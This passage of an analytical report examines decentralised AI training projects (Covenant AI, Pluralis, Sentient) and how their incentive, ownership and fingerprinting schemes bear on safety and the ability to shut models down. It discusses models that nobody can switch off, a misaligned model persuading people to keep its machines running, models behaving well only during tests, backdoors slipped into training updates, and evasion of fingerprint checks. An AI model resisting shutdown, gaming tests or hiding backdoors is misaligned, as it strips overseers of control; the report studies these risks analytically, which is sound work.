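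This weakens the claim that such networks can counterbalance the large companies, at least in the race to build the first AGI. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a thousandfold gap is only a little over four years of frontier progress at fivefold growth a year, and a dangerous ability can remain dangerous four years after a company first had it. Better algorithms and chips also reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI expects decentralised models to trail the frontier by less than the raw figures suggest.

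### What the run did about safety

Lidin and colleagues (2026) tested the base model on seven benchmarks and the chat version on thirteen. All of them measure abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The paper describes no tests for deception, hidden behaviours or help with weapons or cyberattacks, and no training to refuse harmful requests. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a sample answer in which the chat model, asked about open-source AI, listed "malicious exploitation" among the risks.

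Covenant AI fine-tuned the chat version without the network, using public collections of conversations and tasks in areas such as coding and science. Some of the conversations may contain refusals, and the model may have learned to imitate a few of them. Covenant AI then published the weights, including those from intermediate stages of training, under a licence that lets anyone alter them.

The omission probably matters little for this model, because much stronger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were already free to download. It would matter much more if somebody used the same method to train a model a thousand times larger.

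The Gauntlet rewards lower prediction error, and its other checks only establish that a participant did the work, did it on time and started from the right copy of the model. A participant who finds that the model has learned something dangerous earns nothing for reporting it. An update that plants a backdoor can pass if it also lowers the loss on the validator's sample of ordinary text. Each round averages up to 20 updates, which limits one participant's influence, but someone with several registrations has more. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores do not detect.

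Participants can also earn more by training on additional text. A company that wants its model to know little about pathogens can remove text about them from the training data. Covenant AI could have done this with the text it assigned. The Gauntlet can show that participants used the assigned text, but it cannot rule out that they also used other text.

In principle, the same mechanism could reward some kinds of good conduct. The loss depends on which text the validator uses, so including well-written refusals in the sample would reward updates that make the model more likely to refuse. Somebody would have to choose those examples and keep participants from preparing for them, and the model might learn to refuse only requests that resemble the sample. In this run, Covenant AI chose the text, rather than token holders or contributors, so any such safeguard would have come from the company.

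Teutonic, the Steeves project that replaced Covenant AI's on the same Bittensor subnet, has an even narrower reward. Validators test competing models on 10,000 samples of text, and the model with the lowest loss receives all of the subnet's payments until another beats it. Steeves aims to train a model with a trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily. By August 2026 the competition had produced one with 10 billion, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The Block reports that Covenant AI plans to continue its training work outside Bittensor.

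### Consequences for compute rules

Covenant-72B falls between distributed and decentralised training, as Kryś and colleagues use the terms. The hardware came from a community that anyone could join. But Covenant AI chose the model's design and training text, and reduced the size of the updates when progress stalled. A validator selected the updates, and all of them passed through Cloudflare's storage service. A government that wanted to stop the run could therefore have approached Covenant AI or Cloudflare.

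The distinction matters for oversight. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single run, with one owner, across a dozen enormous data centres thousands of kilometres apart. A fully decentralised run might have no single owner and no large data centres, which would make it much harder to stop.

Many AI rules depend on regulators being able to find the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why lawmakers regulate computation instead of data or algorithms: large training runs use so much power that they are easy to detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and officials can count the operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the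 risks and report serious incidents. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that amount. The authorities still rely on developers to report their own figures, since no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them.

Training over scattered machines can weaken rules that rely on spotting large clusters, as Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Covenant-72B was easy to spot because Covenant AI advertised it and the blockchain recorded its participants' registrations. A group that used similar methods but kept its work secret would be harder to spot.

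Kryś and colleagues also worry about the spread of capabilities. People without a data centre now get powerful models mainly from companies that publish their weights. If those companies stopped, a decentralised network could continue to supply such models, and no government could end the supply by persuading a few executives. Fine-tuning can add considerable ability to an existing model, and it suits these networks especially well because it needs less communication than the initial training.

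Governments would keep some influence. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it does not reduce the number a run needs. Covenant-72B's participants used some of the most advanced processors on the market, which export controls can cover. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect such controls to remain useful.

They also see benefits and do not take a side on whether decentralisation is good overall. Cheap models that many people own together could protect individuals and smaller countries from depending on a few providers. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without the owners handing it over, and could let countries cooperate while their data stays at home. Covenant-72B did not test these last two benefits, because its participants trained on public text that Covenant AI had prepared. It did give the public a usable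 model that nobody can withdraw, but the people who trained it were paid in tokens and had no vote on how the model should behave.

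## Pluralis's Protocol Learning and models nobody can switch off

Covenant AI paid its contributors in tokens and then gave the finished model away. Pluralis Research, a startup founded by the AI researcher Alexander Long, wants contributors to own the model they train. It also wants no one, including the contributors, to have the full set of weights. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) calls this approach *Protocol Learning*. He argues that it would lower the overall risk from advanced AI, but warns that it could produce a dangerous model that nobody can switch off.

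### Shares in a model that nobody holds

In Pluralis' *A Third Path*, Long criticises the dependence of today's open models on rich companies that choose to publish their weights. He expects the companies to stop publishing once they need to recover their training costs, and he doubts that volunteers could replace them. The volunteer computing project Folding@home performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak in 2020. The 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could in theory perform about 350 × 10¹⁸. Long concludes that a network big enough to compete would have to pay its contributors.

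Long proposes to pay contributors with shares in the model. Someone who supplies 1% of the computing for its training would receive 1% of the credentials needed to use it. The holder could use or sell these credentials, and would get a say in how the model develops. Because contributors bear the cost of computing, Long expects them to back only models they think will be valuable. This gives them a reason to care about safety only as far as customers will pay for it.

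A language model processes text in a series of layers. In Protocol Learning, each machine holds only one piece of the model, made up of a few consecutive layers, and several machines hold copies of each piece. A question passes from piece to piece until the last one produces the answer. In Covenant-72B's training, by contrast, every participant had the whole model.

The shares would be worth little if somebody could assemble a full copy of the model. To repay contributors for training, the network has to charge customers more than it costs to run the model. Somebody with a full copy has no training costs to recover and can run it in an efficient data centre, so they can charge less. Customers would then leave the network, the shares would lose their value, and people who saw this coming would never contribute. Long therefore requires the model to be *unextractable*, meaning that no person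 or group can get a usable copy with less computing than it would take to train the model from scratch.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

Splitting up the model does not achieve this by itself, because a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes to keep changing the pieces so that pieces from different times don't fit together.

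In a simple model, one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The machines that hold them agree on a random number, say 2. The first machine multiplies its weight by 2 to get 12, and the second divides its weight by 2 to get 2.5, so the product is still 30. They delete the random number and later repeat the process with 3, which changes the weights to 36 and about 0.83. A thief who copied the first piece after the first change and the second piece after the second change would have a model that multiplies by about 10 (12 × 0.83) instead of 30.

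In a real model, the random number is a table of numbers. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, each table has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries. A participant who held neighbouring pieces just before and just after a single change could still work out how to join them, so the network makes newcomers wait for two changes, which takes a minute when there is a change every 30 seconds.

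Long and colleagues found that 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the performance of two small language models, and that answers took about 3% longer. They then tested what would happen if a thief had collected every piece of the Llama model, but at different times. Training these pieces to work together took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch. This falls short of Long's 2024 requirement, but anyone who could afford that much computing could already afford most of what they would need to train their own model.

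The protection might be weaker in practice. In this test every layer was a separate piece, so the thief had to repair every join between layers. A network with larger pieces would have fewer joins to repair. Long and colleagues also ran all their experiments on single machines. Their method does not stop somebody from training an imitation on the model's answers, which they treat as a separate problem.

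They assume that most participants are honest, but a dishonest minority might be enough to steal the model. In a network of 1,000 machines that holds the model in 100 pieces, with 10 copies of each assigned at random, a group with 40% of the machines has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of lacking any given piece. Its chance of holding all 100 is about 55%, or (1 − 0.6¹⁰)¹⁰⁰. If its members save their pieces at the same moment, the random changes do not stop the pieces from fitting together. With 20% of the machines, the group's chance of holding every piece falls to about 1 in 86,000, though it gets a new chance whenever the network reassigns machines.

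### What Pluralis has built

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public training runs, which produced models of 7.5 billion parameters in September 2025, about 8 billion in May 2026 and 13 billion in September 2026. The second, Pluralis-8B, used by far the most text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days.

The model had seven pieces. Outsiders contributed 330 machines during the run, and more than half used the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both expensive gaming cards. At each boundary between pieces, a single passage of text produced about 671 megabits of data, which would take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that it could compress this data about 100-fold. The network processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have, relative to the hardware's theoretical speed.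 The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster.

This is good evidence that a network can train a model in pieces on fairly ordinary hardware, at least at this size. In 2024 Long listed five requirements that no system had yet combined: ordinary internet connections, models too large for one machine, freedom to join and leave, mixed hardware, and resistance to sabotage. Agora largely meets the first four. It relies on a gatekeeper run by Pluralis to guard against sabotage. The gatekeeper checks that newcomers use unmodified software and can bar those who misbehave.

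The run did not test ownership or unextractability. Avraham and colleagues describe a contribution score and a ranking, but no payments or shares. They write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but Pluralis had machines working on all seven pieces and regularly saved copies of the weights, so it evidently had the whole model. Pluralis also did not use the random changes. It trained the model with AdamW, a common algorithm that Long and colleagues say does not work with those changes. Outsiders could not assemble the model because Pluralis kept the first and last pieces to itself.

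The September 2026 run moved a little further from central control. Data passed directly between the machines that held neighbouring pieces, instead of going through separate coordinating computers as it had before.

### How much computing power a network could attract

Long (2024) suggests in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that the approach could lead to the largest models ever trained. His main evidence is Bitcoin, which pays people to run machines that secure its ledger. These machines used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, or 17.12 gigawatts on average. Meta's 350,000 chips would draw about 0.24 gigawatts at full power, so Bitcoin used about 71 times as much power.

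The companies have since reduced that lead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at 946 megawatts. Bitcoin's 2022 figure is about 18 times that. This still compares a worldwide network with a single site, and a company can train one model across several sites.

The larger problem is that Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, because they repeat one specialised calculation and do none of the decimal arithmetic that training requires. Long acknowledges this, which is why he compares electricity use. Bitcoin shows that payment can persuade strangers to invest in a huge amount of equipment, but not that the equipment exists for AI. A Protocol Learning network would have to attract new AI chips, competing with the companies for them. Its payment is also riskier, because Bitcoin miners can sell their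 coins straight away, while the value of shares in an unfinished model depends on how well it turns out.

Pluralis-8B used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total and roughly 1/16,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This is weak evidence of how much computing a paid network could attract, since Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of those addresses got in.

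Even so, the network relied heavily on Pluralis. Early in the run, the company's own dashboard showed it supplying 92% of the computing power. Later, it ran all the machines for the first and last pieces, and these accounted for 30% of the total. If its machines for the other five pieces were equally powerful, its overall share was about 56%.

A bigger network might not spread ownership widely. Long points out that companies can use their data centres to join a decentralised training run and earn shares. If more computing power earns more shares, the companies with the most chips could become the largest owners.

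### Long's reasons for expecting less risk

Long thinks Protocol Learning would weaken the race between developers. If a shared network had more computing power than any company, a company would do better to join it than to compete alone. Smaller countries could also contribute computing power and own part of a leading model, so they would have less reason to fear depending on a foreign one. These arguments hold only if the network becomes very large, which Long thinks requires payment and therefore unextractable weights. They also depend on companies giving up instead of spending more, and on rival networks not racing one another.

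He also argues that everyone would know the training data and the model's design, which would remove the risk of hidden, harmful behaviour. This transparency does not depend on unextractability, since any company could publish the same information. The claim is also too optimistic, because knowing the data and design does not rule out a planted backdoor or reveal how a model will behave.

Unextractability makes such behaviour harder to find. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would prevent safety evaluations and could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. Outsiders could still question the model and study its answers. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model together and publish the results.

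Long's best argument concerns misuse. With open weights, anyone can fine-tune a model in private, but in Protocol Learning any change would require the network's agreement. This benefit holds only if the weights cannot be extracted and the network makes good decisions, and shareholders could vote to remove a safeguard that drives away customers.

A government might have trouble overruling them. Long (2024) writes in the abstract of *Position Paper*, a workshop version of the paper, that decentralisation "circumvents centralized governance efforts", though he still expects it to reduce the risk.

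### The no-off problem

A few people at a company can shut down its model by turning off the servers. In a decentralised network, the model keeps running after some machines leave, as long as the remaining machines together hold at least one copy of every piece. Long calls this the *no-off problem*.

Suppose the owners of the earlier network, with 100 pieces and 10 copies of each, learn that the model is dangerous, and half of the machines leave at random while none join. A given piece disappears only if all 10 of its copies leave, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 100 pieces disappears is 1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%, so the model has about a 91% chance of surviving.

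| Share of machines that leave | Chance that the model stops |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% |

The model would become much slower after half of the machines had left, because every question has to pass through the scarcest piece, which would almost certainly have no more than two copies. But a slow model can still do harm, and new machines could restore its speed by copying the remaining pieces.

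Departures can therefore stop the model only if they happen almost at once. If 10% of the machines left each day and others replaced them, the model might never stop. During Pluralis-8B's training, outside machines left 607 times and joined 669 times. When many left together about two-thirds of the way through, the model's prediction error rose for a few thousand steps, or roughly two days, and then recovered without intervention. Avraham and colleagues count this as a strength, which it is for a useful model. However, Pluralis kept at least four of its own machines on every piece of the model, so departures by outsiders could not have removed any piece completely.

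Random departures are also an inefficient way to stop a model. Someone who knew which 10 machines held a particular piece could stop the model by turning off only those machines, 1% of the network. But the design that Long and colleagues propose assigns machines at random and hides which piece each one holds to prevent theft, and this would also hide that information from the authorities.

### Why profit makes stopping harder

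Suppose customers pay the network $1 million a day, which it divides equally among 1,000 machines. If 500 owners leave on principle and revenue stays the same, each remaining machine's income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 a day. Every departure gives the remaining owners more reason to stay and outsiders more reason to join. Long recognises that a shutdown requires participants to give up their income and newcomers to turn down a profitable offer.

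People who have no machines to turn off can own transferable shares. An investor who bought shares from a contributor would lose money if the model were shut down, and could pay others to keep it running.

Long also argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could get people to add machines, even without being conscious. If it were also misaligned, its ability to earn money would help it survive.

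### The emergency brake that better checking removes

Long describes one way outsiders could halt a dangerous training run, by joining it and ruining the model with bad updates. Whether this succeeds depends on how the network checks contributors' work.

One method is to recalculate a random sample of updates and confiscate the deposit of anyone who sent a wrong one. Suppose the deposit is $1,000 and the network checks one update in 20. A bad update then costs the attacker $50 on average, so 100,000 bad updates cost about $5 million. That would deter someone cheating for profit, but a government could easily afford it.

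The other method is a cryptographic proof that each contributor did the calculation correctly. If such proofs were reliable and took little computation, the network could reject every bad update, however much the attacker spent. Long writes that physical action, such as disrupting communications, might then be the only option left. No such proofs existed for the largest models when he wrote. One difficulty is that different machines round numbers differently, so two honest contributors can get slightly different results.

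Better checking of updates would make it harder to sabotage the training of any model, including a dangerous one. Even without better checking, sabotage is a poor way to stop a dangerous model. Rivals could use it against a harmless model, bad updates might make a model more dangerous instead of useless, and it can't stop a model that has already been trained.

### Whether total risk would fall

Long calls the no-off problem "the most significant long-term risk associated with Protocol Learning" but concludes that total risk would still fall. He does not estimate the size of either effect.

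Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company would stop a dangerously misaligned model in 70% of cases and a network in only 10%. The share of such models that nobody stops would rise from 30% to 90%. To keep the risk from misalignment the same, Protocol Learning's benefits would have to make the network only a third as likely as the company to build such a model. Less racing might give developers more time for safety work, but nothing in Protocol Learning itself makes a model's goals easier to control.

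A company's off switch is not fully reliable either, because managers may notice the danger too late or be unwilling to lose the income. Protocol Learning could also reduce the danger that one company or government uses AGI to dominate everyone else, if ownership really is widely spread. Long's conclusion is therefore reasonable for somebody who worries mostly about tyranny and expects alignment to be fairly easy, but the no-off problem probably outweighs the benefits for anyone who expects alignment to be hard.

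Pluralis's experiments cannot settle this, because the company kept control. It alone ran the 24 machines that held the first and last pieces of Pluralis-8B, and it could have stopped the model by turning them off. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized" and that they ultimately want a network with no central orchestration. If they succeed, the company will no longer be able to stop a model this way. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that people in the field knew about the problem but had no clear solution.

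### What a built-in stopping rule would need

A stopping rule would work best if the network stopped by default and needed regular permission to continue. Agora already has some of the mechanisms this needs. Its gatekeeper gives each machine a signed credential that soon expires, and other machines refuse connections from any machine without a valid one. Avraham and colleagues designed this to exclude individual troublemakers, but Pluralis could also stop a whole run by not renewing any credentials. The credentials' lifetime would roughly determine how long a dangerous model's run could continue after the decision to stop it.

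If one company signs the credentials, it controls the network. Several independent organisations could share the signing, so that the network keeps running only while enough of them agree. Vitalik Buterin has proposed a similar mechanism for pausing AI hardware. The signatories should probably not depend on income from the model, and contributors might be more willing to accept the rule if a fund compensated them for a shutdown.

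The signatories would also need a way to recognise danger. They could agree on tests that the model must pass before each renewal, but they would have to judge it mainly by its answers because nobody could inspect the full set of weights. A model that behaved well only during tests might keep getting permission.

Enforcing a stop order is harder still. Agora's software shuts a machine down when it detects certain technical faults, such as failing two of the last three attempts to average its weights with those of other machines. A similar rule could respond to a stop order. But contributors own their machines, and if enough of them wanted to continue, they could install a version of the software that ignores expired credentials. Building the rule into chips would make this more difficult, but the network would then have to restrict which hardware it accepts.

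Alternatively, independent trustees could hold every copy of one essential piece, as Pluralis did with the first and last pieces of its model. If the trustees turned off their machines, the other pieces would be useless until somebody replaced the missing one. Long and colleagues consider a thief who has most of a model and trains the rest, and determined contributors could do the same. The trustees' piece would have to be large or complicated enough to make training a replacement very expensive. People would also have to trust the trustees to keep it secure and resist pressure to misuse their control, as they now have to trust an AI company to do.

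## Sentient: open models built to stay loyal to their owners

Sentient, an AI project based in San Francisco, wants people to download the whole model, whereas Pluralis wants to protect a model by never letting anyone hold all of it. Sentient still wants to charge people for using the model and punish them for misusing it. Its white paper, *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), is named after the three properties such a model should have: open, monetizable and loyal.

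### Money, votes and the AGI mission

Sentient raised $85 million in July 2024, when it had barely begun to build its platform. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI platform Sentient raises $85M co-led by Peter Thiel’s Founder’s Fund* (2024) names Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures as the other lead investors. The investors told The Block that what impressed them most was the founders, who include Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain network Polygon, and the engineering professors Pramod Viswanath and Himanshu Tyagi.

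Users pay for AI models, agents, data and tools on a network called the GRID with the project's token, SENT. Holders can stake SENT on the ones they consider useful and earn a share of the revenue. According to CoinDesk, staking SENT also gives holders votes in the Sentient DAO on matters such as issuing new tokens. For decisions about a particular model, the white paper suggests a separate vote among that model's owners, in proportion to their shares. The tokens in circulation, about a fifth of the total supply, were worth $98.7 million in August 2026, according to The Block.

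Sentient regards closed-source AGI as the most urgent risk of our time, according to *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a disclosure from the South Korean crypto exchange Coinone. The project objects that a few companies are secretly deciding what AGI will know and whom it will serve. Zerion's *Sentient (SENT)* quotes the project describing the GRID as "the first real step toward open-source AGI". The white paper says a community of builders would govern AGI's safety and keep its development in line with humanity's needs. That could only work if the community kept some control over the models it released.

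### What a maker gives up by publishing weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can charge for every answer and refuse dangerous requests, but its customers have to send it their data, and it can change the model without asking them. If the company publishes the weights instead, a hospital can run the model on its own machines without sharing patients' records, but the company cannot charge the hospital or stop somebody else from training away the safeguards.

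Sentient's researchers want to combine the advantages of both. In their ideal version, the user would need the owner's digital signature to authorise each question, and without it the model would give poor answers. A user who has the weights could delete an ordinary signature check, so this one would have to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would cost about as much as training a new model.

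Nobody has yet managed this for a large language model. Sentient's working version, OML 1.0, lets the model answer people who haven't asked permission and tries to catch them.

### Secret questions with known answers

OML 1.0 relies on *fingerprints*. A fingerprint is a secret question, called a key, that the owner has trained the model to answer in a particular way. If an unfamiliar chatbot gives the trained answers to enough of these questions, it almost certainly runs on the owner's model. The owner can check this without seeing the chatbot's weights.

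The answers have to be unusual but not absurd. Suppose the key is "On Sundays my grandfather always drank", and the model's most likely next words are "coffee" (55%), "tea" (27%), "water" (5%), "milk" (3%) and "juice" (2%). Many models would produce "coffee", so that answer would prove nothing. An answer like "carburettor" would be distinctive, but training a model on thousands of such answers makes it worse at everything else. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping the most likely words that together make up 80% of the probability, then picking at random from the next three. Here the owner would skip "coffee" and "tea" and might choose "milk".

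One match is weak evidence, since another model might say "milk" by chance. Nasery and colleagues assume that this happens at most a third of the time. If the owner asks *M* secret questions and claims the model when more than *m* answers match, the probability of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

With 10 questions and a threshold of 6, this limit is 24%. With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million. The real risk is probably lower, because the original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 1.4%.

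### How many fingerprints a model can hold

An owner needs a large supply of fingerprints, because using one as evidence reveals it to the person under suspicion. Earlier researchers had put at most about 100 into a model. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. Besides choosing the answers carefully, they kept pulling the weights back towards their original values during training and mixed in text that the original model had written.

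They also tested whether fingerprints survive further training for an ordinary purpose, using Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived, or about 5,000. In a test with 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, compared with 9% when the researchers paired ordinary English questions with random answers. A few months earlier, Sentient's researchers had got much worse results with a different model, Mistral-7B, which kept 712 of 1,024 fingerprints after training on Alpaca but only 1,171 of 8,192.

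If every customer's copy has its own set of fingerprints, the owner can also tell whose copy has leaked. Several customers might pool their copies to avoid detection, so Nasery and colleagues put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. In a test with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the researchers could almost always identify at least one of the three once each copy had about 500 fingerprints.

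These results are impressive, but they don't cover every attack. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that someone who sets out to evade fingerprinting can defeat ten recent schemes, including Sentient's own, and still have a useful model. Several of the researchers work for Sentient, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They urge designers to plan for hostile users from the start. Until a scheme can withstand such users, fingerprints will mostly catch people who are careless or make little effort to evade them.

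### From a match to a fine

The white paper describes how Sentient wants to turn these matches into money. The system is aimed at *hosts*, businesses that run a model and offer it to the public:

1. A host signs a licence, locks up a deposit in a smart contract and receives a copy of the model with its own fingerprints.
2. For each customer's question, the host requests permission and pays a fee. The platform sends back a signed receipt and records the use.
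3. Independent checkers, called *provers*, pose as customers and ask the secret questions.
4. A prover reports the host's answer. If it matches the fingerprint and there is no receipt for the question, the smart contract confiscates some or all of the deposit and gives the prover a share.

Provers know the secret questions but not the expected answers, so they cannot easily invent evidence against an honest host. The blockchain also records who owns what share of each model, and smart contracts divide the fees accordingly. Someone who improves a model can earn a share of the new version, and the owners of the earlier version keep part of theirs.

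This could work well for billing. If a host fails to report 1% of its questions, and every fingerprint works, its chance of evading *n* checks is 0.99^*n*. That is 37% for 100 checks and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. If only 60% of the fingerprints still work after further training, the chance of evading 1,000 checks is still about 1 in 400. But a host that has defeated all the fingerprints will pass any number of checks, and one that expects to be caught may still cheat if the deposit is smaller than the gain.

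The full system was not yet running in February 2025, when *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) described usage tracking as the next milestone.

### Loyal to whom?

Sentient uses "loyal" in different senses across its documents. In the white paper, a loyal model works only with its owner's approval. Sentient's 2024 announcement, *OML and the Sentient Protocol*, similarly describes a lock against uses that conflict with the owner's values. Whether this kind of loyalty is good depends on the owner, who could be an arms dealer.

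Oh and colleagues replace the owner with a community. They define loyalty as the sum of ownership, alignment and control. Ownership means that the community approves each use of the model and shares the income, alignment means that the model holds the values on which the community agrees, and control means that it performs certain functions predictably, as the community has chosen. This protects the members from a single boss, but outsiders have no protection if the members agree on values that most people reject.

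Keeping the promise about humanity's needs requires loyalty to people at large, including those who own no share and belong to no such community. A model with this kind of loyalty would sometimes have to refuse its owner, for instance if the owner wanted help to seize power. Sentient's methods are designed for the other two kinds of loyalty, and either could conflict with this one. For example, methods that enforce an owner's wishes also enforce the bad ones.

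### Dobby and the values it learned

In early 2025 Sentient released Dobby, a family of language models that it presented as the first loyal AI. The team built them by further training Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. "Loyal" here meant committed to certain views. According to the larger model's download page, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, the model holds "pro-crypto/pro-freedom stances" and refuses to adopt the opposite ones. Oh and colleagues want Dobby to stay in favour of crypto even when, for example, a user tells it to pretend it has lost its life savings to crypto and explain why Bitcoin is a useless scam.

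The training data included material about crypto, libertarian writing, text derived from Sentient's own white paper, and general exercises in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It also included examples meant to preserve Llama's safeguards, though with fewer flat refusals. Safety was therefore a separate goal from loyalty, with its own data, and a model that held firmly to its views on Bitcoin could still help somebody make a weapon.

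Oh and colleagues complain that at the large companies, a few people choose the training data and internal teams decide on the model's values. Dobby was developed in a somewhat similar way. Its values came from what they describe as a small-scale campaign to collect data from the community, but Sentient's researchers generated further examples and decided on the mixture. Sentient released the 8-billion-parameter versions first and says that people's comments on them influenced the larger one. Fireworks AI's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, a page from a company that runs the model for customers, gives the number of owners as about 700,000. That many people are unlikely to have agreed on a political outlook through a small campaign, and the project more likely attracted people who already liked crypto.

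Oh and colleagues want smart contracts to collect the community's values in future, weighting each person's opinion by their stake. This would be a much more ambitious use of token voting than the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's votes on mergers and software, but it would share the weakness of giving large holders more influence.

Sentient promised that Dobby would keep evolving with the community's input, but it last updated *Dobby-Unhinged*, the collection of Dobby's less restrained versions, in June 2025. In March 2026, the page showed between 15 and 109 downloads for each of four smaller versions.

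### Punishment after the harm

Sentient's researchers propose a way to penalise people who strip out safeguards. Provers could first use fingerprints to establish that a chatbot runs on the community's model, then ask it questions that the original would refuse. If the chatbot answered, the host would lose its deposit. This might well discourage a licensed business from openly selling an uncensored version.

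The same rule could punish a host for making a model more cautious. In Oh and colleagues' main example, a host loses its deposit for retraining a model devoted to free speech so that it refuses to discuss politics. Whether the rule makes a model safer depends on what its owners want.

Sentient's researchers recognise that a fine comes too late for the worst kinds of misuse. In a revised version of the white paper, Cheng and colleagues write that owners can enforce payment afterwards, but that loyalty requires a check before the model produces anything harmful. The original white paper states more plainly that OML 1.0 achieves openness and monetization "but not Loyalty".

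The system also depends on finding a host who has something to lose. Provers can question a public chatbot but not a model on somebody's private computer, and the white paper accepts that such use will go untracked. If a licensed host leaks its copy, the host may lose its deposit, but whoever receives the copy keeps the model. A terrorist would presumably not sign the licence. Requiring a signature and a deposit keeps some people out but also makes the model less open, which is why Oh and colleagues call the arrangement "semi-open".

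Fingerprints show where a model came from but don't reveal its goals, and none of these measures shape those goals. A misaligned model could give every trained answer correctly while its host paid every fee on time. If the model then caused a disaster, it would face no penalty, and its host would lose the deposit only if someone had written a rule to cover the case.

The fingerprint experiments cast slight doubt on the claim that openness exposes faults. A fingerprint is technically a backdoor, and Nasery and colleagues hid thousands of them in a fairly small model with little effect on its test scores. These fingerprints are harmless, but someone malicious might be able to hide dangerous behaviour in published weights similarly.

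### Permission before every answer

Sentient's main reply to these objections is that OML 1.0 is only a first step. In the planned OML 2.0, a downloaded model would not work properly without permission. Cheng and colleagues consider several ways to achieve this. Owners could scramble the program to hide the permission check, but a skilled attacker might unscramble it. They could put the essential parts in secure hardware, which means trusting the manufacturer. Or they could encrypt the model so that a computer can run it without decrypting it, which the researchers estimate often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation.

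They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers eventually reveal enough to build a copy. Owners would therefore have to limit how many answers each user gets. Cheng and colleagues expect the full version to take years of research and compare it to cryptographic methods that took decades to become practical.

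If Sentient's approach worked, owners who discovered that a model was dangerous could stop giving permission, and every copy would become nearly useless. This would come close to the off switch that Pluralis's design lacks. However, it would not improve the model's goals, and the owners would have to notice the danger in time.

Somebody would also have to control the switch. Under the white paper's design, a model's owners can choose either a single computer that grants permission or a network of them, most of which must be honest. Whoever ran a single computer would have the sort of power over users that Sentient criticises in the large AI companies. The operators of a network would receive part of the fee for each answer, so they would lose income if they stopped the model, as would the machine owners in Pluralis's design.

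## Deposits that AI agents forfeit for bad behaviour

Sentient's deposits would come from the businesses that host a model, but other researchers want the AI agent itself to put up the money. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The agent would have to stake tokens before doing anything risky, and a smart contract would confiscate them if it misbehaved. This is the most direct form of the claim that financial penalties can make bad conduct unprofitable.

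### Agentbound tokens

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes giving each agent a token that it cannot sell or give away. This *agentbound token* would identify the agent, record its certificates and past conduct, and serve as collateral. In Chaffer's main example, a trading agent stakes a "market-compliant" token to get live data from a stock exchange. If it manipulates the market, it loses part of its stake in proportion to the offence, and repeated offences lead to a temporary ban. An agent would lose some reputation and access to certain tasks after a minor breach, while a major one would mean losing its token and having to be retrained.

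The judges would be DAOs made up of people and of AI agents with good records. These judges would also stake tokens, and corrupt ones would face steeply rising penalties. If an agent disputed a large fine, a human panel could review the case, and people could override automatic penalties in rare cases. An agent's voting power would depend on its performance as well as its stake, up to a cap, and would gradually shrink if the agent stopped contributing. AI agents would therefore help to judge and govern other AI agents, which is odd if the worry is that such agents may be misaligned.

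Chaffer calls the proposal "purely theoretical" and gives no amounts. It is also unclear what the agent would lose, because a token that nobody can buy has no market price. The token's value would come from the work it lets the agent get. Chaffer suggests that a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a delivery fleet and remain liable for the fleet's conduct. Customers would then rely on a certificate that the fleet had not earned.

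### How large the deposit must be

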